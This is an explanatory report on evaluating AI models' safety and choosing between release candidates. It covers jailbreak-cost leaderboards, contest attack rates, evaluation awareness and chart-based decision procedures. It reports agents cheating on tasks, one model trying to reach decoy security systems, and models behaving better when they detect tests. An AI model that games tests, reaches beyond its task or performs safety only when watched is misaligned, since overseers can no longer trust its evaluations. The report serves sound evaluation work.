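If helpfulness and safety scores are added with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a perfectly helpful but dangerous answer scores 0.6 and a safe but useless one scores 0.4, so training would favour the dangerous answer. Multiplying the scores instead gives both answers zero, because an answer must then be at least partly safe and partly helpful to score anything. A refusal can count as helpful if it explains itself and offers alternatives.

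Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second pair were o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour:

| Measure | Experimental, refusal training | Experimental, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
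|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The safety scores rose by only three points in the first pair and five in the second, but the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third and by half. The share of all unsafe answers fell by about a quarter and a third. The worst failures therefore declined faster than failures in general, and a chart of the share judged safe would not show this.

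On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. At those rates, GPT-5 Thinking would have to give 2.9 times as many unsafe answers as o3 to give as many moderately or highly harmful ones.

A pass-or-fail score can even move in the wrong direction. In the experimental pair, the safe-completion model failed slightly more often on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. If so, the refusal-trained model would have scored higher on a harmlessness axis for that category, although its failures did more harm.

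The severity of failures is just as misleading without their number. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers, ten of them serious. If it then gives 80 additional mildly unsafe answers, the serious share drops from 50% to 10%, but the number of serious answers is still ten. Yuan and colleagues also calculated severity as a share of all answers, safe and unsafe, and the safe-completion models still shifted towards milder harm.

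### Resistance to deliberate misuse

An average over many attempts can hide one attack that usually works. Suppose a tester writes each of 100 harmful requests in 1,000 different styles. One style gets answers to 80 of the requests, and the model refuses every other attempt. The model has refused 99.92% of attempts, but anyone who learns that style can get answers to 80% of the requests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI scores models by how much it would cost to find one. Its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions.

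Testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. Finding one cost less than $300 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24.

FAR.AI cautions that the strongest models have been shown to withstand only the attacks its researchers ran. The figures assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The exact dollar amounts are therefore less reliable than the gap between the models, which is more than a hundredfold.

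Public contests provide a different measure because people adapt their attacks to each model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, ran one in November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate of attacks on the 24 ranked models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra, but only about six for Nemotron. Converting the success rates to harmlessness scores of 99.7 and 88.6 out of 100 would make this difference look modest.

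The contest's overall success rate of 2.8% also combines people with very different results. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke a model at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. A developer worried about skilled attackers would want the success rate for that group, which is higher than the overall rate.

A model can also look weak on one misuse test and strong on another. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while a newer model, Astra, refused 91.5%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. This is probably because OpenAI's figures measure the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the separate classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. The 59% would matter much more if those classifiers failed.

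### Cheating by agents

A model working as an agent can cause harm even when its user has asked for something innocent. Gray Swan therefore has a separate test of reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The misuse columns below show the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, so lower is better throughout:

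| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

All three tests rank these models in the same order, so an average would too, but it would hide how much the gaps between them vary. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological misuse and ten times as high for cheating. The difference in cheating matters most to a business that wants agents to work unsupervised.

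A model that resists misuse may still work dishonestly. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The same model held up against FAR.AI's attacks. Averaging the two results might make the model look ordinary, hiding both its unusually strong resistance to attacks and its unusually frequent cheating.

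After agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised another organisation's systems, OpenAI built tests with decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, so it warns that the figures don't describe normal use. But they do show a large difference between the models themselves, which a test of refusals would not have measured.

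*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier models. Some of the improvement could come from models recognising when someone is testing them.

### Behaviour outside tests

A harmlessness score measures how a model behaves in a test, and a model that notices the test may behave differently in ordinary use. Researchers call the ability to notice a test evaluation awareness. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

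The ability to recognize when they are being tested has spread quickly among AI models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put this evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

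One small experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

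OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models were acting as agents on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

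Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. This may explain why peralice's line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line hinted at the benchmark's purpose by mentioning that it measured behaviour.

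A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its safety score too high or too low. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it, which would make ordinary test scores too favourable. Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite bias in their six models. Their result is reassuring about those models in those situations, but it also means that subtracting a fixed amount from safety scores can't correct for awareness.

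The bias can also put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose one invented candidate mishandles 5% of risky situations whether or not it suspects a test. Another mishandles 2% when it suspects one and 10% when it doesn't. If the second candidate recognises 80% of tests, its measured failure rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

The second candidate looks safer than the first but fails twice as often in ordinary use, assuming it doesn't suspect a test there. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error is systematic.

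The same doubt applies to very good results. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI describes training that reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. It adds that rare but serious failures remained, and that the model's better recognition of tests might have affected the results.

One remedy is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a candidate model would behave after release. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested and covers what users ask, but it may provide little evidence about how the model handles requests that almost nobody has made yet.

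### Capability thresholds

Some safety facts concern what the developer must do when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, OpenAI must also reduce them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

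A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on those flaws, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions OpenAI took without waiting for proof. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and many training and testing jobs remained paused until they met the new standard. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, which it estimated took about 20% as much computing power as the work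 being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

A frontier chart would have counted Astra's hacking skill only as a benefit, as with Moonshot's model. It would also have shown a single best estimate of Astra's ability, although OpenAI's duties began when the company could no longer rule out a dangerous level. A higher harmlessness score, such as from Astra becoming ten points better at refusing to help with fraud, would not have removed those duties, which included isolating the model during training.

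No single benchmark score marks the threshold either. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts assess Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system.

Thresholds have their own weaknesses. Two models with almost the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, leaving their developers with very different duties. OpenAI also wrote the framework, judged whether Astra had reached the threshold and decided when its safeguards were sufficient, so the limit is only as reliable as the company's judgement. Trade-offs also remain after a developer has met its duties. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch and accepted this loss of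 helpfulness in exchange for safety.

### The case for a single score

Despite these losses, a single score has real advantages when people compare models from different companies. One example is the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, whose six tests measure:

- usefulness for answering biology questions that could aid either research or harm
- vulnerability to attacks that get around an agent's safeguards
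- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- willingness to give deliberately false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

The centre runs the tests itself and uses the same ones for every model. Otherwise, companies choose how to describe the safety of their own models, and FAR.AI notes that they usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which doesn't show how it compares with competitors' models. A fixed set of tests makes it harder for companies to publish only the flattering results.

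A ranking can also put public pressure on companies. When the centre launched the index in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led its capability rankings but came ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore safest, risk score, at 33.6. Readers can understand that contrast without knowing what the six tests are.

The index averages six tests, so it treats very different risks as interchangeable. A model that becomes ten points more useful for dangerous biology can keep the same score by becoming ten points less overconfident on academic questions. A company trying to improve its rank would have reason to start with whichever test is easiest to improve. An index of 33.6 could mean 33.6 on every test, or 100 on two of them and 0.4 on the other four. The centre reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5 noted a tendency towards dishonesty and evaluation awareness, although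 the model ranked as the safest.

Most of the benefits come from using the same tests for every model, which doesn't require averaging the results. The centre could publish the six results side by side and still prevent companies from choosing their own tests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* compromises by reporting a separate index for each of four domains: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Readers can therefore see that, over a year, the highest recorded risk rose by 31% in cyber offence and 38% in biology.

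The best argument for combining the results is that separate scores allow another kind of cherry-picking. With six tests, as many as six companies could each claim to have the safest model. An overall ranking prevents that, which makes it useful to journalists, buyers and regulators who want to know which companies are falling behind. A developer choosing between its own candidates has much less need for it, because it already has the separate results and doesn't have to rely on a seller's claims.

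## How should a developer look at the candidates before choosing one?

A developer should rule out unacceptable or clearly inferior candidates before using charts to compare the rest. Leaving every candidate on the chart is risky because people's choice between two good options can depend on which bad ones they see nearby.

### The attraction effect

Adding an option that is similar to an existing one but slightly worse tends to make more people choose the existing one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the added option a decoy. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other options unless people learn something new from it.

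*The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) tested whether the attraction effect occurs in scatter plots. In the study, 305 people chose a gym from either a chart or a table. One gym scored 5 for cleanliness and 2 for variety of machines, and another scored 2 and 5. Some people also saw a decoy, a third gym that matched one of these two on its higher score and was one point below it on its lower score.

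On the scatter plot, a decoy beside the cleaner gym raised that gym's share of choices by 18 percentage points, while a decoy beside the more varied gym raised that gym's share by 3. Moving the decoy from one gym to the other shifted choices by about 21 points, compared with about 14 in the table. These figures are rough because each group had only about 50 people. But only one person chose a decoy, so people could evidently read the charts.

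The effect also appeared on charts with many points. In a second experiment, 73 people made 20 choices between lottery tickets that differed in prize and chance of winning. Each chart had two tickets on the front and 10 to 20 worse ones clustered near one of them. The same two tickets appeared later with the cluster near the other one. In 23% of these pairs of choices, people picked the ticket near the cluster both times, and in 8% they picked the other ticket both times. The average effect was 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 22.

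That average leaves out the 27% of participants who always chose the best chance of winning. Counting them as unaffected would reduce the average to about 10 points. An earlier experiment by Dimara and colleagues, which used a different design, was inconclusive.

A developer's chart can easily contain such clusters. If staff try fifteen versions of one training recipe and three of another, the fifteen will include many failures, and these could make the best model from that recipe look more attractive. The size of the cluster mostly reflects how much time staff spent on the recipe. A tight cluster suggests that the recipe gives consistent results, which can be useful to know if the developer plans to retrain the model but is irrelevant to a choice between two finished models.

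*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) reports two later experiments that tried to remove the effect. In the first, 207 people chose lottery tickets, and about half of them saw the tickets on the front outlined in orange. The outline reduced the effect from 11 points to 5, but the confidence interval for the reduction, −1 to 12, included zero. In the second, about half of another 203 people had to delete every ticket they didn't want until one was left. Deletion reduced the effect from 8 points to 1.3, and the interval for the reduction, 2 to 11, excluded zero.

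Deleting the points by hand took people about 14 minutes, compared with six and a half for clicking on a choice. It is also unclear why deletion worked, because in 30% of trials people deleted one of the two best tickets early on and may already have made up their minds. A computer can remove dominated candidates instantly, but as Dimara and colleagues point out, hiding them assumes that the system has all of the user's criteria. The developer therefore has to decide which criteria matter before removing any candidates.

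### Tables, charts and linked views

Experiments give little reason to prefer one kind of chart for making decisions. *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* compared parallel coordinates, scatter-plot matrices and tables. Participants used them to choose holiday packages, and their choices were checked against the preferences they reported. The three displays did about equally well on most measures, but tables had a slight advantage, mainly because people decided faster with them.

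Bar charts did best at limiting the effect of a decoy in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021), but the result may not carry over to AI models. The 468 participants chose between offers such as magazine subscriptions and coffee gift cards. Overall, adding a decoy raised the share choosing the favoured option from 53.8% to 64.8%. The effect was statistically significant with tables, scatter plots and parallel coordinates, but not with two kinds of bar chart. Many participants were working out a price per unit, which bars make easier to judge by eye, but harmlessness and capability have no such common unit. Separate tests of each display also don't establish that bar charts are better than the others.

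Different charts can be more useful together. *An Evaluation of Perceptually Complementary Views for Multivariate Data* found that people were more accurate on certain tasks when they had parallel coordinates and a scatter-plot matrix side by side, though the combination had a small drawback. The two views were linked, so selecting an item in one highlighted it in the other.

Hakanen, Miettinen and Matković (2021), in *Task-based visual analytics for interactive multiobjective optimization*, recommend using at least two kinds of linked chart, with the exact numbers beside them. They identify seven tasks for the person choosing, including comparing solutions, checking whether a preference is achievable and testing how sensitive the final choice is to small changes. They demonstrate the approach on a wastewater plant with five objectives but don't test whether it leads to better decisions.

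*PAVED* (Cibulski, Mitterhofer and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar tool, which shows designs for electric motors in parallel coordinates. The example in the study has 359 designs and five criteria. Each axis has a filter that is fixed at the good end, so the user can move only the worst acceptable value, which sets a floor directly on the chart. The fixed end at first confused three of the five engineers in the field study, although one of them then agreed that there was no reason to move it.

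Eight experts gave the tool an average usability score of 89.4 out of 100, where 68 is typical. They gave their lowest ratings to the statement that they would use it frequently. The score measures how easy the tool is to use, and the study didn't test whether the engineers chose better motors. *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) reports that people had adopted the tool four years later, which is better evidence that it was useful.

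None of these studies asked people to choose an AI model. A developer's staff know more about their candidates than a shopper knows about an unfamiliar gym, and familiarity tends to weaken the attraction effect. The studies support removing irrelevant candidates and keeping the numbers visible, but the rest of the procedure below depends mainly on the logic of floors and dominance.

### Apply the floors

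The developer should first set a minimum score for each objective, because a high score on one can't make up for an unacceptable score on another. In the five-candidate example, a minimum of 60 on each objective would rule out P on capability, Q on harmlessness and R on helpfulness, leaving M and D.

Each floor needs a reason that doesn't depend on the other candidates. If harmlessness is the percentage of harmful requests refused, a floor of 60 lets a model answer up to 40 out of every 100. That would be far too many for most real products, so 60 suits only this invented example. A developer setting a real floor might start from the number of harmful answers it would accept in a month, divided by the number of harmful requests it expects in that month.

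Capability thresholds also belong in this step. A threshold can be a maximum instead of a minimum when it applies to a dangerous skill that the developer isn't ready to contain.

A candidate should clear each floor by more than measurement error. With 400 prompts per objective, a model whose true score is 58 could easily score 60. A stricter rule requires a measured score of at least 64, which gives 95% confidence that the true score is above 60.

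The margin matters more when there are many candidates. Suppose a developer tests twenty models that all have a true harmlessness score of 58. If a model needs a measured score of 60 to pass, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Requiring 64 reduces that chance to about 16%, and requiring any model that passes to score at least 64 again on 400 new prompts reduces it to less than 1%.

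The stricter rule sometimes rejects good candidates. If the true scores are those in the table, M would reach 64 on all three objectives in about nine tests out of ten, and D would do so in about three. Testing on more prompts would reduce both kinds of mistake.

### Remove dominated candidates

The developer should next remove any candidate that another one dominates by more than measurement error. This check needs the full table, because a two-axis chart can show false dominance. If the invented scores are exact, M dominates D and is the only candidate left, so the developer chooses M even though it looked beaten in every two-axis chart.

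With real measurements, the developer might have to keep D as a candidate for longer, because 400 prompts per objective are too few to confirm M's three-point lead. For a measured lead of that size to be convincing, each model would need to answer about 1,340 prompts per objective if the models were given separate sets, or about 670 if they answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5.

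These figures use a 5% significance level for each objective. A stricter level is unnecessary because M has to lead on all three. If D were as good as M on one of them, the test on that objective would wrongly show M ahead at most 5% of the time.

If a developer sets only floors, applying them before or after removing dominated candidates gives the same result, because any candidate that dominates one above the floors is above them too. But a ceiling has to be applied before dominated candidates are removed. Suppose M dominates D, but M's extra capability includes a hacking skill that takes it over the ceiling, while D stays below. A developer who removed D first and then rejected M would have no candidates left, even though D was acceptable.

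### Compare what remains

Often several candidates will remain, and a table and linked charts help the developer compare them. P scores higher than M on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but M scores 18 points higher on capability. Selecting M on the chart of helpfulness and harmlessness would also highlight it on the capability axis, so the reader could see both sides of the trade-off without having to find M again.

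The charts should show only the candidates still under consideration. Linked views usually grey out the others, which is useful while people are exploring. But outlining the front didn't clearly eliminate the attraction effect, so greying out the rest may not either. A separate list can hold the rejected candidates and the reason for each rejection.

A developer with only two or three candidates left may need only the table. The charts would be much more useful if most of the 60 models in the RACO experiment remained, because that many rows are hard to compare by eye.

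### Open the harm categories

Before accepting the leading candidate, the developer should look at the results behind its scores. M's 68 for harmlessness could be the average of 73 in each of nine categories of harm and 23 in a tenth, such as weapons, while D could score 65 in every category. With these invented scores, M no longer dominates D if the categories are compared separately, and a minimum score of 60 for weapons would leave only D.

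If a category is important enough to disqualify a model, it should have its own floor from the start. This step is for finding problems that nobody expected. When one of these problems disqualifies a model, the developer has to go back to the rejected candidates, because some may have been rejected only because that model dominated them.

Staff should also read the worst answers and take testers' doubts seriously, even if no score reflects them. Testers' doubts were the main warning about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. No minimum score would have stopped the launch, because the company had no test for sycophancy.

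### Change the floors, scales and weights

The developer should then check how easily the result could change. In the five-candidate example, the exact choice of 60 matters little, because M wins with any common floor above 50 and up to 68. No candidate passes a floor above 68, while all five pass at 50 or below, which leaves P, Q, R and M on the front.

What matters much more is which objectives have a floor:

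| Objectives with a floor of 60 | Candidates that pass | Front | When M has the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P, Q, R, M, D | P, Q, R, M | Never |
| Harmlessness | P, R, M, D | P, R, M | Helpfulness and capability weights both above 0.4 |
| Harmlessness and capability | R, M, D | R, M | Helpfulness weight above 0.4 |
| All three | M, D | M | Always |

A developer who sets a floor only on harmlessness still has to choose between P, R and M. Some weights now give M the highest score, because the floor rules out Q, which would otherwise score higher. For example, weights of 0.45 for helpfulness, 0.1 for harmlessness and 0.45 for capability give M a score of 68, and P and R 66.5 each.

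The minimum for helpfulness needs the most scrutiny because it is often a commercial preference, whereas a minimum for harmlessness is easy to justify. In the table, the helpfulness minimum rules out R, which is more capable than M and refuses more harmful requests. If people would still find a model with a helpfulness of 50 worth using, the developer should trade helpfulness off against harmlessness and capability instead of setting a minimum for it.

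Changing the scale of an axis doesn't change which candidates meet the floors or which ones dominate others, because the candidates stay in the same order. Scale can matter when the developer uses weights or a knee to choose among the remaining candidates, and if the winner changes with the scale, the case for choosing it is weak. Replacing the test is a more demanding check. If M falls below the floor on another reasonable test of harmful requests, its original score was a poor basis for releasing it.

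### Record the judgement

The developer should write down what it gave up and why. Choosing M over P means giving up 12 points each of helpfulness and harmlessness for 18 points of capability. Choosing it over Q means giving up 12 points each of helpfulness and capability for 18 points of harmlessness. The developer could defend both trades by saying that it considers any score below 60 unacceptable. That is a value judgement, and it should be written down so that colleagues can challenge it.

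The engineers who used PAVED thought this kind of transparency was one of the tool's most important features, because they have to justify their designs to customers. For a language model, the record should include the floors and the date they were set, the number of prompts, the rejected candidates and any result that would have changed the decision.

### Arbitrary floors and near misses

A floor can reject a candidate for a trivial shortfall. Suppose a sixth invented candidate, N, scores 80 for helpfulness, 80 for harmlessness and 59 for capability. N misses the capability floor of 60 by one point, so the developer chooses M, which is 12 points worse on helpfulness and harmlessness and nine points better on capability. If the floor was a rough guess, this is probably a mistake. With 400 prompts, the developer can't tell whether N's true capability score is below 60.

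The developer should therefore list every candidate that is close to a floor, test it again with more prompts and reconsider the reason for the floor. If nothing important changes between a score of 59 and a score of 60, the developer can lower the capability floor and record the change. It should be much less willing to do this for severe harms. A model that narrowly fails the floor for refusing to help with biological weapons needs more safety training, however good its other scores are.

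If no candidate meets the safety minimum, the developer should delay the release rather than lower the minimum. Dimara and colleagues describe a common decision strategy called satisficing, in which people take the first option that meets all their minimums and relax the minimums if none does. That is reasonable when choosing a flat, but a safety minimum that drops until some model passes gives no protection.

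Setting floors before seeing the results makes it harder to adjust the floors in favour of a preferred model. Otherwise, staff who already wanted to release P could look at the table, lower the capability floor to 50 and claim they had always meant to use that figure.

People often don't know what they want until they see what is possible. Cibulski describes decision-makers as forming their preferences while they learn what performance is achievable. Minimum scores set before then may be too low to matter or too high for any model to reach. Hakanen and colleagues distinguish a learning phase, in which people explore the trade-offs, from a decision phase. A developer can use the previous model or early versions of the new one for the learning phase, then set the minimum scores before the final tests.

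Floors set in advance also give the training team a target, and a team that tunes the model on the test prompts may meet the floors without making it safer. The final tests should therefore use prompts the team hasn't seen.

### More views, more room to choose

Looking at the candidates in several ways also makes it easier to pick a flattering chart. In the five-candidate example, P, Q and R each look best on one of the two-axis charts, and M looks best on a chart of distance from an ideal point, so a team could support any of the four with an accurate chart.

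The developer can limit this by deciding in advance what each step may do. The developer can remove a candidate that falls below a floor, exceeds a ceiling or is dominated by another candidate. The team can use charts to raise questions about a candidate or to compare the remaining ones, but not to bring back a model that failed a floor. The record should include every chart the team looked at, so that a reviewer can see whether the one in the release announcement is typical.

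Setting rules in advance won't help if the people who write them already know which model they want and roughly how it will score. Someone outside the training team should therefore set the safety floors and approve any later change to them.
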